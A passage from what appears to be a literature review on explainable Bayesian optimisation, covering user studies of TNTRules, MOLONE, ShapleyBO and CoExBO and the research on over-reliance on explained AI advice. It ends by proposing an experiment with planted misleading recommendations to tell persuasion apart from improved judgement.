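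The researchers found no evidence of over-reliance. Of the participants with successful results, 55.7% tried only values within the suggested ranges, and the rest also tried values outside them. But all the explanations were truthful (the row in the table of advice and decisions where the system is right), so the study could not show whether people would have followed misleading ones.

The task also differed from a live search. The explanations came from TNTRules, which works only after a search has ended, so participants were adjusting a finished recommendation and their choices did not affect what the optimiser would propose next. A chemist using CoExBO judges proposals from a model that is still changing, and each choice determines what data the model gets.

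### MOLONE's five participants

Chakraborty and colleagues tested MOLONE with five AI researchers. MOLONE lists arguments for and against two candidates. The task was artificial so that participants could not use specialist knowledge, and it had five inputs and four outcomes. Participants tried to make the first three outcomes as large as possible. Each person made ten choices without explanations and then ten with them.

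Average utility was 1.69 without explanations and 1.83 with them. An automated chooser that always picked the better option also reached 1.83. Chakraborty and colleagues did not measure trust, and the experiment included no deliberately misleading explanations.

As in the egg study, the order was fixed, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The paper calls this a comparison between groups, but the same five people took part in both conditions. Its statistical test also seems to count more than one result per person in each condition. Five values for each of the three conditions would give a test statistic of at most 14, but the reported value is 18.87. Repeated results from one person are not independent, so the reported significance probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

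The task makes the result harder to apply to a laboratory. According to the paper, participants could see the candidates' outcomes as well as their inputs, so they could have identified the better option by adding three numbers. The explanations may have helped by drawing attention to the relevant outcomes. A chemist choosing between two untested recipes has only predictions of their outcomes.

The final utility is also a weak measure of how accurately people chose. In a simulation on the same problem, an automated chooser that made 6 wrong choices out of 32 did as well as one that used MOLONE's explanations, so a search on this problem can evidently recover from occasional mistakes.

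### ShapleyBO's simulated users

Rodemann and colleagues evaluated ShapleyBO without showing anyone an explanation. They started with data from 15 people who had lifted a 2 kg load in a back-support exosuit and said which of two assistance settings they preferred. The researchers used these answers to estimate how much each person would like any combination of settings.

A second Bayesian optimiser then played the part of the user. It began with 90 data points about the person's preferences, while the main optimiser began with three, and it explored more. It could replace the main optimiser's proposals with its own. Rodemann and colleagues compared five arrangements over 40 simulated searches of ten trials each:

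- the main optimiser alone
- the simulated user alone
- a team in which the user intervened at every second trial
- a team in which the user intervened if the proposed settings looked unusual
- a team in which the user intervened if the proposal's Shapley values looked unusual

The team using Shapley values did best on average for all 15 people, and the advantage was statistically significant for 10 of them. This suggests that Shapley values contain information about when to intervene that the proposed settings alone do not. The comparison with the simulated user alone shows that the team's success was not simply due to the user's extra data.

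A simulated user calculates a ratio exactly and applies the same rule every time, whereas a real user might misread the bars, ignore them after a few trials or accept a bad proposal because the display looks scientific. The simulated user has no attitudes to measure and cannot be persuaded, so the simulation cannot show whether explanations increase trust or whether persuasive ones cause over-reliance. Rodemann and colleagues call for a study with real users and suggest that their intervention rule would need a more intuitive display.

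### Over-reliance on explained advice

Research on other kinds of AI advice has tested cases where the system is wrong. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw a plain-language explanation, and some saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. The advice was right for 75% of the cars, whether or not the two assessments agreed.

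Explanations led people to follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Because most of the advice was correct, decisions became more accurate overall. With a less accurate system, the same change in behaviour could have made decisions worse.

When participants saw that the two assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, even though the advice was no more likely to be correct in those cases. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

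CoExBO could create a similar problem because it displays maps from both the surrogate and the preference model. If both favour the same recipe, a chemist may treat this as two independent pieces of evidence, even though the models are not fully independent.

Mishra and colleagues also cite two broader reviews. In one, covering 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. In the other, AI assistance improved performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

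These findings are compatible with the results of the egg study, where the explanations included which settings to change and by roughly how much. Such information can improve results even if people become no better at judging advice, whereas an explanation that only justifies an answer gives a person little to act on beyond accepting or rejecting it.

Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to check advice predicted their reliance on it better than the presence of an explanation did. A chemist can compare a claim about a familiar salt with past experience, but has no similar check for a new additive. Explanations may therefore be least useful for catching errors where the expert's knowledge is weakest. In COBOL's battery experiments, described earlier, CoExBO also had difficulty converging on the materials that experts knew least about.

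*Show me the evidence* divides remedies for over-reliance into two broad types. Some encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the system and how reliable it is. MOLONE fits the first type because it gives arguments without recommending a candidate. CoExBO's displays of uncertainty fit the second.

Another remedy of the first type is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. According to Mishra and colleagues, it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. In a laboratory, a chemist could predict which recipe will do better before seeing the optimiser's explanation. This would add a minute or so, which would hardly matter if the trial takes a week.

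### Repeated choices with feedback

In an optimisation search, unlike in a series of unrelated judgements about cars, the expert works with the same optimiser many times and sees measured results along the way. This feedback could teach the expert when to rely on the optimiser, and so reduce the over-reliance seen in other experiments.

CoExBO's message about each choice relies on the surrogate's prediction for the untested candidate. If that prediction is wrong, the message may label an expert's good choice a mistake. After repeated messages like this, the expert could learn to agree with the surrogate instead of recognising its errors.

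A search is also too short for an expert to learn from results alone how reliable the optimiser is. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether its advice is right 60% or 80% of the time. Even if every trial showed clearly whether the advice was right, the chemist would need about 54 trials to tell the two rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way, which is more than the 40 trials in the battery study.

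The optimiser also becomes more reliable during the search as its surrogate improves. A chemist who rightly overrides several early proposals may become too sceptical of later ones. The participant who kept to personal preference may have done this, but Adachi and colleagues do not report enough about individual choices to tell. An explanation that increased reliance equally throughout the search would do the most harm early on.

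In CoExBO, over-reliance could also affect later proposals, because each choice updates the preference model. If an expert keeps accepting the plain optimiser's candidate out of deference, the preference model learns to favour similar settings. The preference-adjusted candidate then reflects less of the expert's knowledge, and the system loses a source of correction. Experiments with independent cases cannot detect this effect, because one answer does not change the next advice.

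The tendency to treat agreement as proof could plausibly carry over to optimisation, because it does not depend on the kind of decision. Estimates of how often people override bad advice are less likely to apply, because electrolyte experts know more about their subject than most people judging used cars, and they see measured results during the search. But they may also be more confident in their own mistakes.

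### A study that could settle the question

A better test would give experts simulated searches in which the researchers know the true result for every setting. The functions from the battery study would be suitable. Each participant would complete four searches on different electrolytes: one with explanations, one with feedback on their choices, one with both and one with neither. This would separate the effects of explanations and feedback, which CoExBO's study combined.

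The researchers would randomise the order of these conditions and the electrolyte used in each. Practice would then affect all four conditions equally on average, and knowing one electrolyte's peak would not reveal another's.

In every round, the system would recommend one of two candidates. In 10 of the 40 rounds, chosen at random, the researchers would plant a recommendation for a clearly worse candidate. The explanation for that recommendation would come from a surrogate fitted to altered data, so it would accurately describe a wrong model and look like any other explanation. The planted rounds would not update the surrogate used in the rest of the search, so a participant's mistakes there would not affect later proposals.

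Participants would record a choice before seeing the recommendation and its explanation, and a final choice afterwards. The researchers could then count, at every step, how often good advice corrected a mistake and how often bad advice changed a right choice into a wrong one. A short trust question every five rounds would show whether stated trust rose and fell with the system's reliability.

The study would need far more than four people. If participants override 40% of planted recommendations without explanations, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% would require about 385 planted recommendations per condition, or 39 searches, assuming the choices are independent. But choices by the same person tend to be alike, and even a correlation of 0.1 between them would raise the requirement to about 73 searches. Having each person take part in every condition could reduce that number.

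If explanations made people follow the good recommendations and the planted bad ones more often by the same amount, this would be evidence of persuasion. If people followed more of the good recommendations and overrode more of the bad ones, it would show the explanations had improved their judgement, even if trust scores did not change.
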